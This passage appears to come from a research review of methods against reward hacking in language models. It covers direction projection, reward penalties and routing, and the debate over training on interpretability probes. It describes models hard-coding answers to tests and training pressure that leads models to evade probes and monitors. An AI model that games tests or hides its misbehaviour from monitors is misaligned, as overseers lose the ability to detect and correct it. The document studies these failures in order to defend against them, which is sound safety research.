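| Multiplicative penalty | 15.0% / 6.8% | 67.8% / 50.6% | 52.2% / 48.8% |

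Projection appears to lower Phi-4-mini's LeetCode solve rate by about a sixth, from 15.2% to 12.6%, while the multiplicative penalty barely lowers it. Wu and Tang attribute the differences between methods to sampling error in the tests. They do not state how many problems they used from LeetCode, but the drop there would need about 1,400 independent answers from each model to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 3-point drop on that test amounts to five problems.

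Training runs also vary by chance, and a larger test set would not remove that variation. The largest change in the table is a 6.6-point gain on MBPP for Llama-3.2-3B with the multiplicative penalty. There is no obvious reason why penalising a shortcut direction should improve basic Python when there is no shortcut to take, so the gain may be due to chance. If so, chance could also produce a loss of 2.6 points.

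The difference between the two penalties is another reason for doubt. When a correct solution and a failure both have shortcut scores one standard deviation above the group's average, the additive penalty at α = 2 lowers their rewards to 1.5 and −1.5, which keeps them 3 points apart. The multiplicative penalty gives them about −1.6 and −0.2, so the correct solution gets the lower reward. If shortcut scores were unrelated to correctness, the multiplicative penalty should interfere more with learning to solve problems correctly, yet it did better on LeetCode in both models. Either correct solutions tended to have low shortcut scores, or the measured gap is mostly noise.

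Projection could still plausibly reduce capability. Wu and Tang projected out the direction only while the model wrote its rollouts, so training would reinforce answers from a slightly different model than the one it updates. This mismatch could slow learning even when the direction plays no role in programming.

The damage should also grow with the number of directions deleted. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing 256 random directions from a 768-dimensional layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, reduced performance by up to 42% on Dyck, a bracket-matching task. A similar random control reduced performance by only about 2% on parity, where the model must tell whether a count is odd or even. A single benchmark can therefore miss the damage. Nadaf deleted only four directions out of 5,120, a far smaller intervention. Deng and colleagues' trusted subspace restricts learning much more,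 and the choice of its rank is a tradeoff between room to learn and protection from hacking.

Projection should be judged against other ways of preventing hacking, some of which preserve capability. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several in reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All kept hacking below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task: penalising detected hacks, and removing hacks from the examples used in earlier fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting also suppressed hacking, but it reduced task performance more.

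*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises changes in the model's next-token predictions on the prompt but not on its answers. On three tasks where ordinary training produced hacking rates of up to 100%, this kept hacking under 3% and matched or improved true accuracy. Ordinary KL regularisation had stopped a model from learning algebra with swapped symbols, a problem this method may avoid because it doesn't constrain the answers. The method also doesn't require finding a hacking direction, so a projection would need to match these results to justify the extra work.

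### Depicting bad behaviour

Projecting out a direction to stop a model from cheating could also weaken its ability to reason about cheating, if the same direction supports both. A coding assistant needs that ability to recognise a fake test in someone else's program and explain how it works.

Nadaf made a similar measurement after blocking the write core, the eight shared directions of weight change in misaligned models. He compared the log-probability of a capable answer in character with that of a refusal of similar length on 120 prompts that asked for villain dialogue, explanations of malware, or critiques of code security. The average margin in favour of the capable answer was 9.31 nats after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.50 with the write core blocked, and 9.56 with a random subspace of the same rank blocked.

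Converted to odds, the average preference for the capable answer fell by a factor of about 330, to about 33 to 1 in its favour. Because the alternative is a refusal, this preference reflects the model's willingness to answer as well as its ability, so a model that could still write villains well but had become more cautious would score lower. Having people or a judge model rate the villains the model writes would separate ability from willingness.

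The baseline of 9.31 is also a problem, because it comes from a model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice, and Nadaf gives no corresponding score for the original model. The fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to write harmful text, so part of the drop may be a return to normal. The random control is weak here too, because ordinary fine-tuning uses the write core far more than it uses a random subspace, and blocking any heavily used subspace might reduce the margin.

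Even so, the loss in capability seems too large for the benefit. The write-core filter lowered the margin for broad misalignment by only 0.54 nats, while it lowered the margin for depicting bad characters by 5.81. These numbers come from different prompts, so they can't be compared exactly, but the result failed Nadaf's own requirement that the benefit exceed the loss. Both margins also treat harmful text as the positive side, so anything that makes such text less likely lowers both. Nadaf planned a weaker version that removed four-fifths of the component, but did not run it. If that version kept most of the benefit and restored the ability to write villains, the two effects would be separable.

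The activation projection is the more important case because it prevented misalignment completely. Nadaf did not run the villain test on that model, so he cannot say whether the projection removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character. Running the same 120 prompts on the projected model would be an easy way to find out. In a similar test for reward hacking, researchers could ask the trained model to find hacks in other models' code.

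### What a fair comparison needs

*Steering RL Training* compares interventions with a model trained in the same environment with the loophole closed. A successful intervention should hack no more than that model and solve at least as many problems. This is a much stricter test than beating a model that hacks freely, because such a model usually learns little of the intended skill.

The stricter test sets a target of 15.2% for Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini runs on LeetCode. With the loophole open, the multiplicative penalty reached 12.0% and projection during rollouts reached 6.1%. The runs with the loophole closed help separate the effect of each intervention from the effect of the open loophole. If the two effects simply add, the multiplicative penalty itself caused 0.2 points of its 3.2-point shortfall, and the open loophole caused the other 3.0. Projection itself caused 2.6 points of its 9.1-point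 shortfall, and the open loophole caused the other 6.5. In both cases, the hacking that the intervention failed to stop seems to have reduced the model's skill more than the intervention did.

Each comparison also needs several training seeds. If solve rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment would need nine or ten runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 2.6 points. Fewer runs would be enough to detect a large drop in solve rate, but not to show that a method barely reduces capability.

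Removing a random direction as a control can show whether a capability loss comes from the chosen direction or from deleting any direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used ten random directions for each of 472 combinations of concept and model, and the concept direction beat all ten in every combination. More random directions therefore don't make the control much harder to beat, and in a training experiment each one requires a new run. A more informative control would remove an unrelated but meaningful direction that the model uses about as heavily as the chosen one.

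The full experiment would have six conditions. The model would be trained with no direction removed, with the chosen direction removed, and with the control direction removed, each with the loophole open and closed. With the loophole closed, comparing removal of the chosen direction with no removal would measure how much the intervention impairs ordinary learning, and comparing it with removal of the control direction would show whether the impairment is specific to the chosen direction. The runs with the loophole open would show how much the model learns to do the task legitimately when it could exploit the loophole instead.

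## Whether training on internals spoils them as a check

Developers who train on a model's internals can also lose their ability to inspect the finished model, a loss that no test of skill measures. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique", after a 2025 post of that title by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. His rule is to train only on a model's output, not on the method that produces it or the techniques people use to analyse that method, because training on those techniques teaches the model to defeat them. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* notes that he was discussing chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Others have since applied the rule to activations.

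### The objection in steps

Applied to removing a direction, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's internals are a useful check because training has not optimised against them.
2. Optimising against a check favours bad behaviour that the check cannot detect.
3. Removing a direction during training is a way of optimising against such a check.
4. Removing a direction therefore weakens the check.

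*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the first premise. Rewards can teach a model not to show an intention to misbehave, but its activations may still contain signs of that intention because they aren't directly supervised. Training does shape activations indirectly, since they help produce the answers that are highly rewarded, so no internal check is entirely independent of training.

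The second premise can hold even if the model isn't deliberately hiding anything. If a probe catches nine hacks in ten and training discourages those nine, the tenth is still rewarded and becomes more common. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, because "training on internals" covers operations that work very differently.

### Keeping interpretability as a held-out test

Machine learning researchers keep test examples out of the training data, since a high score on examples the model has already seen proves little. Many critics want interpretability to serve as a similar test of whether a model is safe. In the discussion below *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one commenter says internals need more protection than behaviour because developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If they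 train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, the commenter says, they have nothing further to check.

The commenter also worries that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment. Companies would be tempted by a method that seemed to solve reward hacking, even if no independent detector could confirm that it had.

Nanda, who wrote the post, considers the loss of a held-out test the strongest concern, but doesn't accept that training on internals should be off limits. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and whether internals are a more fragile proxy than outputs is an empirical question. If linear probes fail, other interpretability tools might still work, such as nonlinear probes or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Nanda also doubts that there is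 much to lose yet, because no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough.

Nanda defends such methods by arguing that training tends to take the easiest route to a good score. An intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by getting around it, but if there is also an acceptable way to do well, the intervention only has to make the bad route harder than the good one. By this reasoning, projection should be safer on programming problems that the model can sometimes solve honestly than on problems where the hack is its only source of reward.

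The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. The critic's point about the burden of proof is a good reason not to use these methods in a frontier model yet, but also a reason to study them, since only experiments can show whether they cause concealment. Nanda expects the engineering difficulty to delay their use in frontier training, though another commenter thinks the necessary changes would take a few days at most.

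### Goodfire's plan and the criticism of it

The dispute became more heated in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by its chief scientist Thomas McGrath, proposes examining what a model would learn from each training example and choosing which parts to keep. In his example, a training text contains solutions to mathematics problems written in pirate slang. An SAE splits the gradient from that text into labelled parts, and developers keep the mathematics but discard the slang.

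McGrath says that simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model finds another way to express the concept, but the essay gives no experiment to support this. Nadaf's gradient filter also failed, though apparently because very little of the update lay in the persona subspace. Goodfire's principle is to avoid fighting what the model learns from the data. Goodfire lists concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing among its inspirations, so its objection to gradient projection does not extend to every method of removing a direction.

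Its main example is *Features as Rewards*, which trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract false claims. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the trained model's text:

s = p(h₀(y)),

where y is the text, h₀ gives the frozen model's activations and p is the probe. The trained model's own activations do not appear in the formula, so it can change its score only by writing something different.

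The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, and Goodfire reports that the probes still worked on the trained model's activations. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted, and the other 48 came from the correction process. The result is encouraging, but hallucination is a relatively easy case because the model can always earn reward by admitting that it doesn't know.

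McGrath suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing the finished model. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, while a test before release can use slower ones, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. He acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be.

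In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, Satya Benson asked whether this plan was the forbidden technique under another name. Benson thought selecting parts of a gradient might differ from penalising whatever a detector finds. The commenter JBlack replied that it would differ only if developers could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they did not understand. This problem is serious when the unwanted behaviour earns reward, as a hack does, but matters less in the pirate example, where the model can learn the mathematics without the slang.

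Other criticism concerned Goodfire itself. When themanxloiner asked in *themanxloiner's shortform* whether the funding round was important, one critic replied that Goodfire's business was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, which would probably make interpretability harder. McGrath answered that he would endorse such methods in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for separating training tools from testing tools. He thought the leading AI companies were unlikely customers but would not rule them out. The critic welcomed the answer but still doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to assess the risk, given its commercial focus and its past use of non-disparagement agreements with employees. McGrath said that its standard contracts no longer include them.

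### Conditional defences

In a reply to Benson, Steven Byrnes argued that some AI designs might safely connect interpretability to reward, though he took no position on Goodfire or on language models. He gave human compassion as an example. People react to the belief that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must in some way have access to their beliefs, yet compassion generally doesn't fade with age.

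Byrnes attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires separately and updating them in different ways. Reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that the reward system reads, so nothing directly pushes those beliefs to become unreadable. He adds that an action that the reward system happens not to detect could still become more common. Language models lack this separation between beliefs and desires because the same gradient trains all their weights. His defence is therefore a reason to investigate other designs, but it offers little support for removing directions from current models.

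*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, written in mid-2026 at the research group Aether, defends some uses of training on internals in language models. It responds to Goodfire's launch of Silico, a training platform on which the company had reproduced its hallucination work. The paper's main condition, which it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, is that developers who train on one measure of alignment keep other measures that are uncorrelated with it.

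The post argues that probes are safer to train on than chain-of-thought monitors, because developers can train new probes on other data and layers. But if misbehaviour disappears from the written reasoning and continues in the activations, no chain-of-thought monitor can find it. People also read the chain of thought directly, which they could never do with raw activations. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a held-out probe being independent of the one used in training.

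### How much each operation encourages hiding

The third premise is more plausible for some operations than others. The table orders five operations from most to least pressure to hide.

| Operation | What happens when the internal reading is high | Support for its place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through a probe | Training changes the weights to lower the reading, even on the same text | A derivation and some experiments |
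| Rewarding a low probe score | Training makes that text less likely | A derivation, with mixed experiments |
| Filtering data with a probe | The example is left out of training | Mostly argument |
| Fixed projection | Nothing, because no reading affects the loss or reward | Mostly argument |
| Routing | The behaviour keeps its reward but trains removable weights | Argument, and an experiment with a text monitor |

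The best evidence for the top of the order is Fel and colleagues' finding that a probe stayed more reliable when no gradient passed through it. Wehner and Fritz (2025) ran a weaker test in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on toxic comments with a toxicity probe's score added to the loss. That probe's AUC ended at 94.2, compared with 97.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, but newly trained probes reached 97.3, so the damage was small and specific to the probe used in training. However, each condition had one run, and the penalty barely reduced toxic answers, from 38% to 35%, so stronger pressure might do much more damage.

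Rewarding a low score removes the direct pressure on the activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) proves this for standard reinforcement learning. It also found that training against a deception detector can produce either honesty or concealment.

Activations can still change as a side effect. The Aether post describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded models for harmful answches that a probe did not flag. When the original and trained models processed identical text, about 30% of the evasion remained, so that part must have come from changed activations. This was a severe test because the models had no honest way to earn a high reward. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where honest solutions could also earn reward, strong probe penalties combined with a strong KL penalty usually produced honest models.

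Putting more pressure on one probe does not necessarily do more damage overall. A commenter on Nanda's post expects reinforcement learning to be worse than differentiating through a probe, because what reinforcement learning teaches may fool many probes, while differentiating mostly breaks the one probe used. Wehner and Fritz's results with new probes fit the prediction about differentiating. Nanda is more concerned about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, since this could favour representations that no probe can read. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, retraining the probe periodically made little difference to the model's honesty, but this does not show whether new probes still work on the model.

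Filtering training data with a probe favors bad examples that the probe misses. If 10 of 100 examples are bad and the probe removes nine of them without any false alarms, only one of the remaining 91 is bad, but it is of a kind that the probe doesn't detect. This selection happens only once when developers filter a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning a missed hack can spread.

Wehner and Fritz also tested a kind of filtering. Gemma-3-1B wrote five answers to each prompt, a probe picked the most and least toxic, and they trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. In a comparison run, a classifier that read only the text picked the pair instead.

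| What picked the answers | Toxic answers after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 86.6 | 77.0 |
| One probe | 14% | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 99.4 | 99.2 |

Training on the text alone damaged the probes more than training on the probes themselves did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based preferences lead the model to keep the features that probes use. A simpler explanation is that the text classifier removed more of the obvious toxicity and left cases that are harder to classify. The toxicity rates come from only 100 prompts and one run per condition, so the differences could also be noise. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that output-only training leaves internal checks intact.

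Fixed projection never rewards a low reading, but training can still develop the behaviour along other directions, and a probe that reads only the deleted direction would miss it. In the long *BLOCK-EM* runs, a developer watching only the 20 penalised latents would have thought the model was safe. The second search found other latents that controlled the misalignment, but it started from a model already known to be misaligned.

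Routing should create the least pressure to evade detection because a detected hack keeps its full reward. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, a penalty led the model to a hack that the monitor missed, while routing did not. Their monitor read text, so the result supports the general argument about pressure but doesn't show what routing does to probes.

### A fall in monitor accuracy

*Steering RL Training* looked for signs that its monitors became less effective during reinforcement learning. In runs that ended in reward hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose modestly. No gradient passed through the probe, so if the model learned to evade it, it did so under indirect pressure alone.

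The team had too few hacked runs to conclude that evasion caused the fall, although some answers made them suspect it. At least two of the hacked runs used a language-model judge, which reads text rather than activations, so the figure isn't specifically about internals.

A change in the mix of rollouts could produce the same fall. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 95% of ordinary rollouts and 75% of hacks. Its accuracy is 95% when there are no hacks. When hacks make up 80% of rollouts, its accuracy is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 95 = 79%, which is 16 points lower even though the monitor is no worse at recognising either kind. Reporting the share of hacks caught at each stage would help separate the two explanations, because a change in the mix alone would not affect that share.

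### What other probes and layers can show

Developers could test for damage with probes kept out of training. If these probes still separate known hacks from honest answers, the model still represents that difference in a readable way, which would be good evidence against widespread damage. The test could not rule out other bad behaviour, because it covers only behaviour already labelled.

A detector with a high AUC can also fail in practice. Wehner and Fritz think their training lowered toxicity scores overall while largely preserving their order. If toxic answers used to score around 0.8 and now score around 0.4, an alarm set at 0.5 no longer goes off, even if harmless answers score lower still and the AUC is unchanged. Choosing a new threshold requires new labelled examples.

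Training new probes on the finished model also requires examples of the hack. The post *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* in which ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe influencing the reward, taught models to hard-code the answer to a visible test. The AUC of general deception probes still fell from about 99 to between 38 and 66, even for probes trained after the reinforcement learning. An AUC below 50 means that the probe tended to rate hacks as more honest than honest answers. A new probe trained on examples of the hard-coding scored 100. The models still contained the information, but a developer would not have the examples needed to find it if nobody had noticed the hack.

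This drift weakens the first premise, since a probe can become unreliable even if nobody trains against it. To measure the harm from removing a direction, researchers should therefore compare the loss in probe accuracy with the loss from the same training without the removal. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift, but the projection experiments by Nadaf and by Drake and Eberstadt measured the models' behaviour, not the effect on held-out probes.

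Held-out layers are only partly independent of the layer where the projection is applied. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a probe one layer after the projection reads nearly the same vector as a probe at the projection. A probe several layers earlier is further removed from the projection, but training changes those layers too, and if the model learns to write different text, every layer processes the new text.

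Probes can also point in different directions and still miss the same hacks. Ten of Wehner and Fritz's probes, each trained on different examples, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, but that doesn't establish that they make different mistakes. Two probes that each miss 10% of hacks will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same hacks. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the probes fail together, both on identical text and on each model's own answers. Identical text isolates changes in the activations, while the models' own answers also include changes in what they write.
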